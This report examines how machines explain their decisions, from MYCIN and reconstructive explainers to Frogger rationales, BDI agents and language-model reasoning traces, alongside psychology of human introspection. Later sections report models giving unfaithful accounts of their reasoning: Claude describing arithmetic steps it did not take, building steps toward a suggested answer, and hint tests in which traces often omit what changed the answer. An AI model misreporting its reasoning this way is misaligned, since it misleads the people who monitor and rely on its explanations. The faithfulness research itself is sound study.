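In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, Ylikoski (2009) treats understanding as an ability. Someone who understands a thing can say what would happen if part of it were different, and can often predict, control or repair it. The sense of understanding is a feeling, and only a fallible sign of that ability. It is useful because it lets people stop looking for information once they have enough to get by, but if it comes too early, they stop before they have enough.

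People often feel that they understand something before they do. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported what they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again. Ratings fell after people tried to explain in different versions of the experiment, and by about half a standard deviation in two of the original studies. People overrated themselves less on facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta.

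One of the several causes Keil suggests matters a good deal for human-style explanations. People who know what a car's brakes are for may feel that they know how brakes work. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* similarly suggests that people replace the hard question of how a device works with the easier one of what it does. "I wanted a doctor to reach him before it did more damage" explains only what the decision was for. If Keil is right, the woman could still feel that she knows how the software reached that decision. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments was listening to a machine, but it would be easy to test.

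The fall in ratings partly reflects things other than the illusion. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, asked some participants to explain one device and then to rate six devices again. In the second of their three experiments, ratings of the device that people had explained fell from 3.47 to 3.11. Average ratings of the five devices that they had not explained fell by a similar amount, from 3.47 to 3.03. Ratings also fell, from 3.56 to 3.37, among participants who explained nothing and only typed out a description of a bedroom. So part of the effect comes from rating something twice, and failing to explain one device, such as a zipper, seems to lower people's confidence about others, such as helicopters. This does little to weaken the comparison of judges and algorithms by Bonezzi and colleagues, because a general loss of confidence would not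 explain why ratings for the judge fell about twice as far as ratings for the algorithm.

People can also be more satisfied with one useful explanation than with another that teaches them just as much. In 2023, Greta Warren and colleagues tested explanations for a program that predicted whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. Some participants learned that a driver was over the limit because he had drunk a lot. Others learned that he would have been under it if he had drunk less. The second group reported more satisfaction and trust. Both explanations made people better at predicting the program's answers, but neither helped more than the other.

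### Irrelevant neuroscience

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) added information that sounds explanatory to good and bad explanations of 18 psychological findings. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some versions of each also cited brain scans to attribute the curse to frontal lobe circuitry, which added nothing to the logic of the explanation.

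All groups rated the good explanations higher than the bad ones. Adding neuroscience raised ratings of the bad explanations among 81 novices and 22 students in a neuroscience class, but not among 48 experts. The experts rated the good explanations lower when they included neuroscience.

Later studies mostly support the effect but suggest it is smaller and less consistent. Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015), in *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, tested 322 people and found that length and neuroscience each made an explanation more satisfying. They also describe an experiment in which brain images had no effect beyond that of the text. In *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues report an online study of 430 participants in which neuroscience raised ratings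 mainly among people with less expertise, as before, but did not clearly help bad explanations more than good ones.

Their classroom data give less support to the original finding. Over about 14 years, 887 students in Göttingen each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the good explanation's average rating from 0.83 to 0.28 and hardly changed the bad one's, which went from −0.04 to 0.07. Because the students rated explanations of only one finding, this pattern may be specific to that example.

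Bennett and McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found that superfluous science in an explanation had a small but reliable effect on laypeople. The effect was stronger when experimenters asked how satisfying an explanation was than when they asked how convincing it was or what verdict a jury should give. Indurkhya needs people to accept decisions, so the weaker results on convincingness and verdicts are the relevant ones for him. Superfluous science may make an explanation more satisfying without persuading many more people.

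Väth and colleagues also found, arguably more worryingly, that their online participants gave bad explanations an average rating of 0.20 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 0.89 for good ones. The bad explanations explained nothing, whether or not they included neuroscience, yet even some experts rated them highly.

### Which features help a listener judge

Ylikoski's definition suggests sorting these features by whether they help the listener work out what would have changed the decision, or object to the decision on relevant grounds. The experiments mostly measured ratings, so the sorting below relies more on argument than on data.

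| Feature | What the woman can do with it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Compare herself with the man on the point that decided the order | The explainer picks a flattering comparison |
| One or two causes | Ask the nurse to check them | The decisive cause is missing |
| A goal or reason | Object to the goal, or to the belief behind it | The software had no such goal |
| Fit with her beliefs | Spot a claim that contradicts what she knows | She and the explainer share a mistake |
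| Simplicity | Remember the explanation and repeat it to someone else | The true explanation has more parts |
| Length, jargon, an empty "because" | Nothing | She feels that she has understood |

The first three are the most useful, and a human-style explanation can supply all of them. "He went ahead of you because his blood pressure was dangerously low and yours is normal" gives the woman a claim she can check and dispute. At Southside, where the registration desk determined who went first, the same sentence would lead her to check the wrong thing. These features help a listener judge a decision only to the extent that the explanation is faithful.

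Reasons and goals mostly help people judge whether a decision was justified. If software ranked one patient above another because he had private insurance, the lower-ranked patient could object without knowing how the software weighed its inputs. But a goal by itself is hard to check, because almost any ranking of patients is compatible with wanting to save lives.

Fit with existing beliefs can be a good or bad reason to accept an explanation. People are right to distrust an explanation that conflicts with what they know, as when a nurse reads that a patient has no pulse while he is talking to her. But the same habit can also preserve her mistaken beliefs. If she believes that women exaggerate pain, an explanation that discounts a woman's pain will seem natural to her.

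The woman could judge better if she knew how often the software ranks patients wrongly. But that is a statistic, and Miller's survey suggests that statistics don't satisfy people. A designer who tested explanations by asking patients how satisfied they were might well leave out the error rate and keep the jargon.

### Should a machine give reasons?

Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle nevertheless offer a reason for machines to explain themselves the way people do. As Miller reports it, people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, so they will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. People may also supply such terms themselves if the machine doesn't. Given a list of weights, the woman may decide that the software dislikes young people, and a designer might prefer to give her an accurate reason before she reaches that false conclusion.

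It is unclear how seriously people take the human-like traits. Herbert Clark and Kerstin Fischer argue that people treat a social robot rather like a ventriloquist's dummy, playing along with the character while knowing it is a machine. Someone who is playing along may enjoy hearing "I wanted to help him" and still want a different sort of answer when a prison sentence is at stake. Even if people do expect reasons from machines, it doesn't follow that they should get them, since people can expect things that don't help them, such as antibiotics for a cold.

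The more serious objection is that a machine may have no human-like reasons to report, whereas people usually have reasons even when they are wrong about them. This objection may matter little at Northside. If the software estimates each patient's risk of dying and puts the patient at highest risk first, "it thought he was in more danger than you" is a fair summary, even if "thought" overstates what the software does. The philosopher Dennett would accept the word more readily, because he holds that we can treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so lets us predict what it will do.

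Southside fails even this generous test, because anyone who believed that the software was worried about the man's heart would wrongly predict that it would also hurry through a man with the same symptoms who registered at desk 1.

Malle's theory allows a different answer there, and de Graaf and Malle's argument doesn't rule it out. People explain some things without citing reasons. They explain a sneeze by its cause, and they often explain a colleague's prejudice by where the colleague picked it up. "It learned from old records in which patients from desk 3 were usually very ill" is an ordinary explanation of that sort, and at Southside it would be true. The woman probably wouldn't find it compelling and would ask to speak to the nurse.

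## Ways to build a machine that explains itself as a person would

Programmers in the 1970s wrote programs that explained a decision using a log of how it was made. Many later designers composed the explanations separately, from textbooks, moral principles or the remarks of people doing the same job as the machine. Explanations composed this way are usually easier to read, but they may not reflect how the machine made its decision.

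### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on which organism was probably causing an infection and which drugs to give. Its medical knowledge consisted mostly of if-then rules taken from experts. Under Rule 9, for example, being gram-negative and round is strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) that an organism is *Neisseria*. The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it searched for rules that could settle the identity, then tried to establish their conditions by applying other rules or prompting the doctor for information.

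*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program answered questions about its reasoning. As it worked, it built a "history tree" that recorded each goal, the rules it had tried and whether each rule had succeeded. In the sample consultation, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program goes one step up the tree and replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It prints the rule that connects the question to that goal, listing the conditions it has already established separately from the one still open. A second WHY goes up another step, to the goal of identifying the organism. HOW goes down the tree, so when the doctor asks how the program established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it cites Rule 27. When the doctor asks how it knew the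 gram stain result, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

These answers draw directly on the process that made the decision. The programmers built every rule from 60 building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule it had used into English. If someone changed a rule, its explanation changed too. The program could read every part of the process except its own rule interpreter, the code that chose which rule to try next, so the programmers built their knowledge of the interpreter into the routines that answered questions.

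MYCIN had explanations before its developers created EMYCIN, a general-purpose version without the medical knowledge. Indurkhya wrongly states that they were first added in EMYCIN. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the team's own history, reports that the first journal article on MYCIN already included rudimentary explanations in 1973. Edward Shortliffe had added a debugging command that printed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the team realized that an English version would be useful to physicians. Randall Davis expanded this into WHY and HOW, and by 1975 explanation was a major topic of the second article. EMYCIN later took over these features almost unchanged.

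Indurkhya would have a better case if he had said that MYCIN's explanations were not good enough. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, recounts how William Clancey tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules and found that the program could not justify them. One rule says not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under seven. The programmers never included the reason, which is that the drug discolours young children's teeth, so a student who asked about the rule would learn only that it existed. The explanation was faithful, but it did not justify the rule.

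William Swartout's XPLAIN explained the advice that a program gave on the heart drug digitalis. An automatic programmer wrote the program from a model of the medical facts and a set of general principles, and recorded how each part followed from them. *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems* (Lacave and Díez, 2004) describes how XPLAIN generated explanations from this record. Because the record shows how each rule was derived, an explanation can justify a rule as well as report it.

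The MYCIN team expected explanations to help doctors accept the program's advice. The 200 physicians they later surveyed rated good explanations as the most important requirement for an acceptable system. This supports Indurkhya's interest in explanation, though the survey only shows what doctors said they wanted. The team also expected to persuade doctors by showing them the program's actual reasoning, so that the doctors could take responsibility for acting on its advice.

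### A separate line of explanation

A faithful log can be hard to follow for anyone who did not build the system. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, complained that existing explanations were little more than a trace of detailed steps, which suited the engineers who maintained a system much better than the people who used it. They proposed treating explanation as a separate problem, which a second program would solve after the first had reached its decision.

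Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning a system followed from the line of explanation a second program constructs. In Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX, the expert system produced clues about its reasoning. A filter selected which clues to pass on, and an explanation module with its own knowledge of the subject looked for concepts that would justify them. Another module put the result into ordinary language.

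Suppose triage software combines 40 measurements in a formula. The filter might pass on only the man's low blood pressure and his place at the front of the queue. The explanation module could connect them by generating the explanation that his heart might be failing, even if the formula contained nothing about heart failure. The clues would come from the decision process, but the connection between them might not.

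Wick defends this by pointing to human experts, who remember only part of how they solved a problem and fill the gaps with related knowledge, such as what they have read in textbooks. He suggests that this freedom may be one reason human explanations are so good. He would also let the explainer describe a simpler method than the one the system used if the real one was too complicated for the user. That goes beyond leaving out detail, since the user could come away with a clear understanding of a method the system never applied.

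Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, went further than Wick and Thompson and ignored the trace altogether. Their program, RIETO, explained plans for shaping metal parts on a lathe. When a user asked why a plan called for a cutting insert of size 15, RIETO searched the knowledge base for rules that fitted the job and supported that choice, and found one that recommended a square insert of that size for medium cuts. The user could then ask why the rule was valid and where it came from, and RIETO would cite a textbook.

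Kühn and Birk take seriously the objection that this deceives the user. They agree that developers need the real trace to check that a system works correctly, but argue that users mainly need to know whether a plan is good. An explainer can help with that even if its arguments played no part in making the plan, as long as those arguments favour whatever would work best in practice. They expect the explainer to evaluate a single choice better than the planner did, because it can use knowledge that the planner had to leave out to finish at all.

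RIETO could also produce arguments against a plan, which is an advantage over a module that only defends decisions. If a user suggested an alternative and all the relevant arguments favoured it, RIETO reported that the alternative was better.

Their defence only partly works at Southside, where the triage software relies on the registration desk. If the hospital added an explainer like RIETO, with good medical knowledge, the explainer would still tell the woman about the man's blood pressure. But if a man with the same symptoms had to wait because he registered at desk 1, and asked why, the explainer would find that the medical arguments favoured him and report that the software had made a mistake.

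So the explainer may catch a bad decision when someone questions it, but not a bad rule that happens to give the right answer. Kühn and Birk ask whether a system will use the same knowledge in later cases, but they treat this as a question for developers. Users also need the answer to decide when to check a system.

### Arguments on a blackboard

*Incorporating Human Dimension in Autonomous Decision-Making on Moral and Ethical Issues* (Indurkhya and Misztal-Radecka, 2016), published three years before Indurkhya's essay, proposes a more detailed design for generating moral arguments. In this design, many small programs called experts share a workspace called a "blackboard". When something relevant to an expert appears on the blackboard, the expert processes it and posts its result, which other experts can use. A controller decides the order in which the experts run.

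The blackboard has layers, with concrete facts at the bottom, concepts of varying generality in the middle, and moral justifications at the top. Some experts work within a layer and others connect one layer to another. Indurkhya and Misztal-Radecka illustrate this structure with the crash of Germanwings Flight 9525. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot locked the pilot out of the cockpit and flew the plane into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He had severe depression and had hidden from his employer that he was unfit to work. The case raises the question of whether therapists should have to warn employers about such patients, and whether airlines should ban pilots who have ever been treated for depression.

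Indurkhya and Misztal-Radecka give several of the steps a system might take. With the gaps filled in from their descriptions of the experts, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The bottom layer contains the facts about the co-pilot's illness, his concealment of it and the crash.
2. A reasoning expert, which makes inferences within a layer, posts the suggestion that therapists should notify the authorities if they consider a pilot mentally unfit to fly.
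3. A generalization expert turns "airplane pilot" into "operator of passenger-carrying vehicles". This allows another expert to post a broader rule on a higher layer, requiring therapists to tell employers about severely ill patients who do such work.
4. A moral-norm expert contributes the principle that society should be protected from harm by individuals. A justification expert uses it to support the rule.
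5. Another reasoning expert infers that patients may avoid therapists who have to report them. A justification expert can use this against the rule, because a pilot who avoids treatment may be more dangerous.
6. An instantiation expert looks for particular cases that fall under the general concept, such as train drivers. An analogy expert then examines whether an argument about one case also applies to another.

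The analogies can also come from more distant subjects. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded, the American government halted all deep-water drilling. Judge Martin Feldman objected to the blanket ban, writing that "Not all planes are going to crash." He later compared the ban to canceling all marathons because of the Boston Marathon bombing. Indurkhya and Misztal-Radecka want their system to produce arguments like his. In the Germanwings case, it might generate the argument that one crash does not justify grounding every pilot who has had depression.

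The user would receive arguments for and against each course of action and then choose. Indurkhya and Misztal-Radecka distinguish systems that persuade people by introducing bias from systems that support a choice by presenting the possibilities without bias. They say they want to build the second kind, but they also want each argument to be persuasive. A system could meet both aims by making an equally strong case for every option, but Indurkhya and Misztal-Radecka do not explain how it would do that. They acknowledge that the reasons presented with the options may determine which one the user chooses.

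Here the user makes the decision, so the question of whether the explanation reports the machine's decision hardly arises. It does arise if someone attaches the blackboard to a machine that has already acted, as the explanation module of the later essay would require. The blackboard would then contain arguments for and against the machine's action. If the module showed only the favourable ones, without checking whether they had influenced the machine, it would produce rationalizations. Showing all of them would give people a better basis for judging the action, but would probably make some less willing to accept it.

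Indurkhya and Misztal-Radecka proposed the design but left implementation and evaluation to future work. The experts would have been hard to build at the time, since even the objection about patients avoiding therapists depends on a lot of everyday knowledge. A language model could now write most of these arguments in seconds, but somebody would still have to decide which ones the user should see.

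### An explainer for people and machines

The theologian Marius Dorobantu and the computer scientist Yorick Wilks suggest giving both machines and people a separate software companion to explain their actions. They call it an orthosis, after the medical term for an external brace that supports part of the body. It would offer explanations of what its person or machine has done, in terms of rules, causes and outcomes.

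They argue that people are about as opaque as machines that learn from data, and that we can't rely on introspection to find our real motives. A court can't read a defendant's decision off his brain either, so it looks for the motives and desires that best explain his behaviour. A companion that had talked with its owner for years would have much more evidence, possibly including confessions.

Such an explainer would not need access to the process that made the decision, but its explanations wouldn't necessarily be worse than those of a program like REX. If a companion watched the Southside software for a year, it might notice that patients from desk 3 went in early whether or not they had alarming symptoms, and it could then find the real cause without examining the model. To do this, it would have to compare many decisions and test its explanation on new ones. If it only composed a sensible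 account of each decision separately, it would probably miss the desk's influence, as would an explanation drawn from a medical textbook. Dorobantu and Wilks want the companion to find the best explanation, but they don't say how it would distinguish that from one that merely sounds familiar.

### Reasons from people playing Frogger

In the arcade game *Frogger*, a frog has to cross a busy road and then a river, where it jumps between floating logs. Upol Ehsan, Mark Riedl and colleagues built a system to explain the moves of a program that had learned to play the game by trial and error. Such a program learns to estimate how much reward will follow each possible move, and it usually picks the move with the highest estimate. Saying that the frog went right because that move had the highest estimate would be accurate, but most people would not find it very informative.

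Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, tried to generate what a person would say after making the same move as the machine in a game. They recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played and collected 225 pairs of moves and remarks. They used these pairs to write rules that generated similar sentences for any situation in the game. They then trained a neural network, of a kind used for translating languages, to turn the state of the game and the latest move into a sentence.

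On three different game maps, the network produced the right type of sentence between 69 and 80 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 20 per cent for always choosing the most common type. A sentence counted as right if it matched the rule the researchers had written for that situation, so the test measured whether the explanation fitted the game, not whether it fitted the program's reason for moving.

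They also compared three robots that made identical moves. One gave the generated explanations, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed the numerical values. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), a retrospective on the project, reports that 53 people watched videos of the three. The viewers found the human-style explanations more satisfying than the alternatives, although only the robot with the numbers displayed anything about how the program chose its moves.

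For the next version, described in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues trained a network directly on what players said. After each move, the game paused for ten seconds and turned on the player's microphone. Software transcribed the explanation, which the player could correct immediately or in a review at the end. Because players often repeated a move for the same reason, the researchers added a button to reuse the last explanation.

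The researchers trained two versions of the explainer. The "focused-view" version received only the seven-by-seven square of cells around the frog, about as much as the game-playing program needed to choose well. The "complete-view" version received the whole board. They replaced about a fifth of the cells with dummy values during training to make this version generalize.

The two versions could give different reasons for the same move. When the frog went right, the focused-view version's explanation was that there were cars to the left and in front. The complete-view version's explanation was "I moved right to be more centered" and that this gave the frog more time to react to cars from either side. A player could reasonably give either reason, but neither version received the values the program used to choose its move, so the reasons they gave may not have affected the choice. The complete-view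 version could even mention a log outside the program's view, which on Malle's account could not be the program's own reason.

Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations do not necessarily reveal the true decision process, and that users who need something deeper may need other explanations too. They also replaced the word "rationalization" with "rationale", partly because the old word suggests making excuses, although it was a fair description of the method.

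Participants rated how much confidence the explanations inspired, how human they seemed, how well they justified the move and how easy they were to understand. The trade publication HealthExec reports that explanations written by a human did better than those generated by the AI or chosen at random. Ehsan and colleagues concluded that both versions of their explainer produced plausible explanations. In a second study, people generally preferred the more detailed explanations when they wanted a stable idea of how the program behaved. These came from the complete-view version, which was more likely to mention things the program hadn't considered.

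This may do little harm while the program plays well, since on Dennett's view we can say that a program that reliably avoids cars wants to avoid them. The explanations are more likely to mislead when the program makes a mistake. The explainer learned from people who had reasons for their moves, so it may give a sensible reason for a move that the program made because of a flaw in its training.

### Agents with beliefs and goals

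Designers can avoid inventing reasons for an agent's actions afterwards by building a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. It stores statements about its surroundings as beliefs and chooses plans for reaching its goals based on its current beliefs. When someone asks why it did something, it can look up the goal and beliefs that led to the action.

For example, a virtual firefighter in a training simulation might walk to the fire engine because its goal is to measure the danger of an explosion. It believes that the engine contains an explosion meter and that the meter measures this danger. Reciting all of this would be tedious, so the explainer has to choose what to include. "I went to get an explosion meter" would be enough for most trainees, though a beginner might also need to know what the meter is for.

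In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer compared four methods of choosing which beliefs and goals to mention, and asked 20 trainees which explanations they found most useful. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues point out that explanations taken directly from an agent's reasoning need no information beyond the agent's own model, but question whether they will be good enough. Some later designers have the agent log each goal as it adopts it, so that the explainer can trace an action back through the log.

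This is essentially MYCIN's method with a vocabulary closer to the one people use about themselves. Unlike the Frogger explainer, it can produce a human-style explanation that also draws on the process behind the decision. But designers have to write the decision procedure in terms of beliefs and goals from the start. Attaching this kind of explainer to an existing neural network would not give the same result, because the network has no list of goals to look up.

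Even then, the explanation depends on how honestly the programmers have named things. Southwick notes that in systems like MYCIN, programmers' variable names appear in the explanations. In a BDI agent, a goal named "relieve suffering" could produce the explanation "I wanted to relieve his suffering", even if the code for that goal admitted whichever patient would occupy a bed for the shortest time. The log would correctly record the goal that led to the decision, but the goal's name would mislead anyone who had not read the code.

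### Language models

Language models can explain almost anything in human terms without a separate explanation module. They first learn to predict text, much of which consists of people giving reasons for what they think and do. Further training then encourages answers that people find useful. In a sense this resembles the Frogger method, except that the models learn from a vast range of written explanations instead of a few players' remarks.

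The simplest approach is to ask a model for an answer and then ask it why. The model writes its explanation from the conversation so far, including its own answer. It can also use some of the internal results it computed while processing that conversation, so the explanation might draw on whatever produced the answer, but the usual training doesn't ensure this. A language model can write a good explanation even for an answer that someone else wrote and attributed to it, whereas MYCIN had to consult its history tree to answer a HOW question.

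As a model writes a reasoning trace, each new piece of text becomes part of the input for the next, so the trace can influence the answer that follows it. Around 2022, researchers popularized asking models to work through a problem step by step, which often improved their answers in arithmetic and logic. Companies later used reinforcement learning to train models to do this at length. The model attempts many problems, and training strengthens the patterns of writing that lead to correct final answers.

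This encourages traces that help the model solve problems, which are not necessarily complete reports for a reader. DeepSeek found that an early version of its R1 model mixed languages in its traces, so it added a reward for keeping to one language. This made the traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Wick faced a similar conflict between what works for the system and what its users can follow, and dealt with it by writing a separate explanation.

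Companies have often done the same with reasoning traces. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it hid the original trace from users and showed them a model-written summary. It wanted to keep the unedited trace available for monitoring, and also cited competitive advantage. DeepSeek let users read R1's trace when it released the model in January 2025. Later that year, Google and Anthropic adopted summaries for their main reasoning models.

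Such a summary can omit something that affected the answer at either of two stages. First, the trace itself may leave it out, which researchers test for by changing the input and checking whether the change appears in the trace. Second, the summary may leave out something that was in the trace. Suppose Southside replaces its software with a language model, and the trace includes a passing remark that patients from desk 3 are usually very ill. A summarizer that has to reduce several pages to two sentences could easily include the blood pressure but omit the desk.

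## Whether the explanation reports what the system did

Indurkhya's best defence of a module that gives convincing reasons, which may not be the real ones, is that people are no better at explaining themselves. Psychologists have tested how well people know why they did something. Their results suggest how much we can fairly ask of machines. They are also relevant to language models because those models learned to explain themselves from what people wrote.

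### How well people know their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a fake consumer survey in which 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, perhaps because shoppers like to see everything before they decide. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have mattered, virtually everyone said no.

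In another of their experiments, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon". Students who had learned that pair were more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. Eight such cues doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked about the word pairs directly, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. But for some cues nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than could have been influenced.

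Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by looking for a plausible cause, without consulting their memory of how they decided. Their best evidence is that people who only read a description of an experiment made much the same guesses as the participants. If the participants had been looking inward, they should have known something the readers didn't. On this theory, people are often right about their reasons, but only because the real cause is often obvious.

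Nisbett and Wilson are careful not to conclude too much from their results. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. Some people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. A student who said "I like the Tide box" may have been partly right, since the word pair could have influenced the choice between detergents the student already liked.

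A later experiment used a card trick to catch individual people giving reasons for a choice they hadn't made. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the participant to explain the choice. For three of those pairs in each session, the experimenter secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

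Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Counting what they said in interviews afterwards raised the total to no more than 26 per cent. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* that these interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but were afraid to speak up. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of swapped and unswapped faces. Some people cited features that only the face they had rejected had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, so those reasons can't have produced the choice.

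But other participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally chosen. One praised a smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. So at least some explanations drew on the original decision. Johansson and colleagues mention the radical view that people might usually invent their reasons even when nobody swaps the photographs, but their experiment can't establish this. The experiment does show that people can give a sincere, detailed reason that had nothing to do with their choice, and that a listener can't tell this from how they give it.

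People report what influenced their choices much more accurately when they have been deliberately comparing options. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) report five studies with 1,144 participants. In some of them, people chose 100 times between two homes that differed in nine ways, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. Morris and colleagues used the choices to work out how much each attribute had actually mattered, and compared this with the ratings. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, and 0.57 when people chose between films. About half of the people choosing homes had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were much less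 accurate about their shortcuts, such as ignoring everything except the most important attribute.

Nisbett and Wilson's theory can explain some of this, because size is a plausible reason for choosing a home. But it also implies that a well-informed observer should do as well as the person who chose. Morris and colleagues showed observers all of a participant's choices and paid them for accuracy, and the observers still did worse. People therefore seem to have some access to how they decide. The participants only had to report on attributes they could see on the screen, so we don't know whether they would have noticed an influence like the position of the stockings.

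Indurkhya is right that people often miss influences on their decisions, but it doesn't follow that their reasons are generally made up. A triage nurse could probably say fairly accurately how much weight she gives to chest pain, even if she has no idea that she also sees well-dressed patients sooner.

### Adding 36 and 59

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) compares a language model's account of a calculation with the calculation itself. The model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, using two paths at once. One path roughly estimates the total, and the other works out only the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. If the estimate puts the total between 88 and 97, for example, the answer can only be 95.

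When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for doing them, because people don't write down how they do sums in their heads. Like the people Nisbett and Wilson studied, Claude gave an explanation that anyone could have guessed without seeing the process inside.

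Claude's explanation justifies the answer, since carrying the 1 proves that 95 is correct, and a pupil checking homework needs nothing more. But it could mislead someone trying to predict Claude's mistakes. A child who forgets to carry the 1 will write 85, whereas a machine that makes a bad rough estimate but gets the last digit right might just as easily answer 105.

The researchers couldn't read the two paths directly from the model's neurons, for the reasons given at the start of this report. *Circuit Tracing*, one of the two technical papers behind the work, describes how they trained a "replacement model", which substitutes more interpretable parts, called features, for parts of the original. A feature might become active for a particular word or idea. For a given question, the researchers then graphed which features had influenced which others on the way to the answer.

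Researchers can test such a graph by changing something inside the original model. For example, Claude answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the graph includes an intermediate step for Texas. When they replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". The swap should have made no difference if Claude hadn't been using the Texas step.

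This is much better evidence than asking the model, but it's incomplete. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short questions, and that the tools may create some of what researchers see. Tracing a question of a few dozen words also took a person several hours. Work by a separate group at MIT, summarized by the physics and AI research institute IAIFI, supports the finding that language models don't add the way people are taught in school. The models in that study represented numbers as points on a helix.

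Claude explained the sum only after giving the answer, so this example is little evidence about reasoning traces. The same study also looked at problems where Claude wrote out its steps, and those steps matched what the researchers found inside the model in some cases but not others. When asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude wrote that it was using the square root of 64, and the researchers found features for that step. When asked for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation that the researchers could find no trace of. If the researchers also suggested an answer, Claude sometimes started from that answer and wrote steps that would lead to it.

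### What happens when researchers plant a hint

A much easier test also uses planted suggestions but doesn't require access to the model's internals. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint was probably the cause, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

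Miles Turpin and colleagues popularized this test in 2023. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), they found that suggesting an answer or reordering the options could change a model's answer without a corresponding change in its stated reasoning. Tamera Lanham and colleagues instead altered the reasoning trace by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the model still gives the same answer, it can't have depended much on what the trace said. Their results varied considerably between tasks and models.

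Those models lacked the later training that rewards long reasoning, and such training seems to help. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described a hint's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without that training. Later in 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic got less encouraging results with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a thorough-looking trace isn't evidence of faithfulness.

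Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. The hints changed the answer to the suggested one in 10,276 cases, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, managed 89.9 per cent and the worst, Seed-1.6-Flash, 39.7 per cent. Larger models were not reliably better. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

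| What the model reads before the question | Traces that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| It chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A data label gives this as the correct answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

The models were worst at acknowledging the two social influences, a respected person's opinion and the wish to be consistent. People have a similar weakness. Nisbett and Wilson cite research by Bibb Latané and John Darley, whose participants were less likely to help someone in distress when other people were present, but insisted that the others had made no difference.

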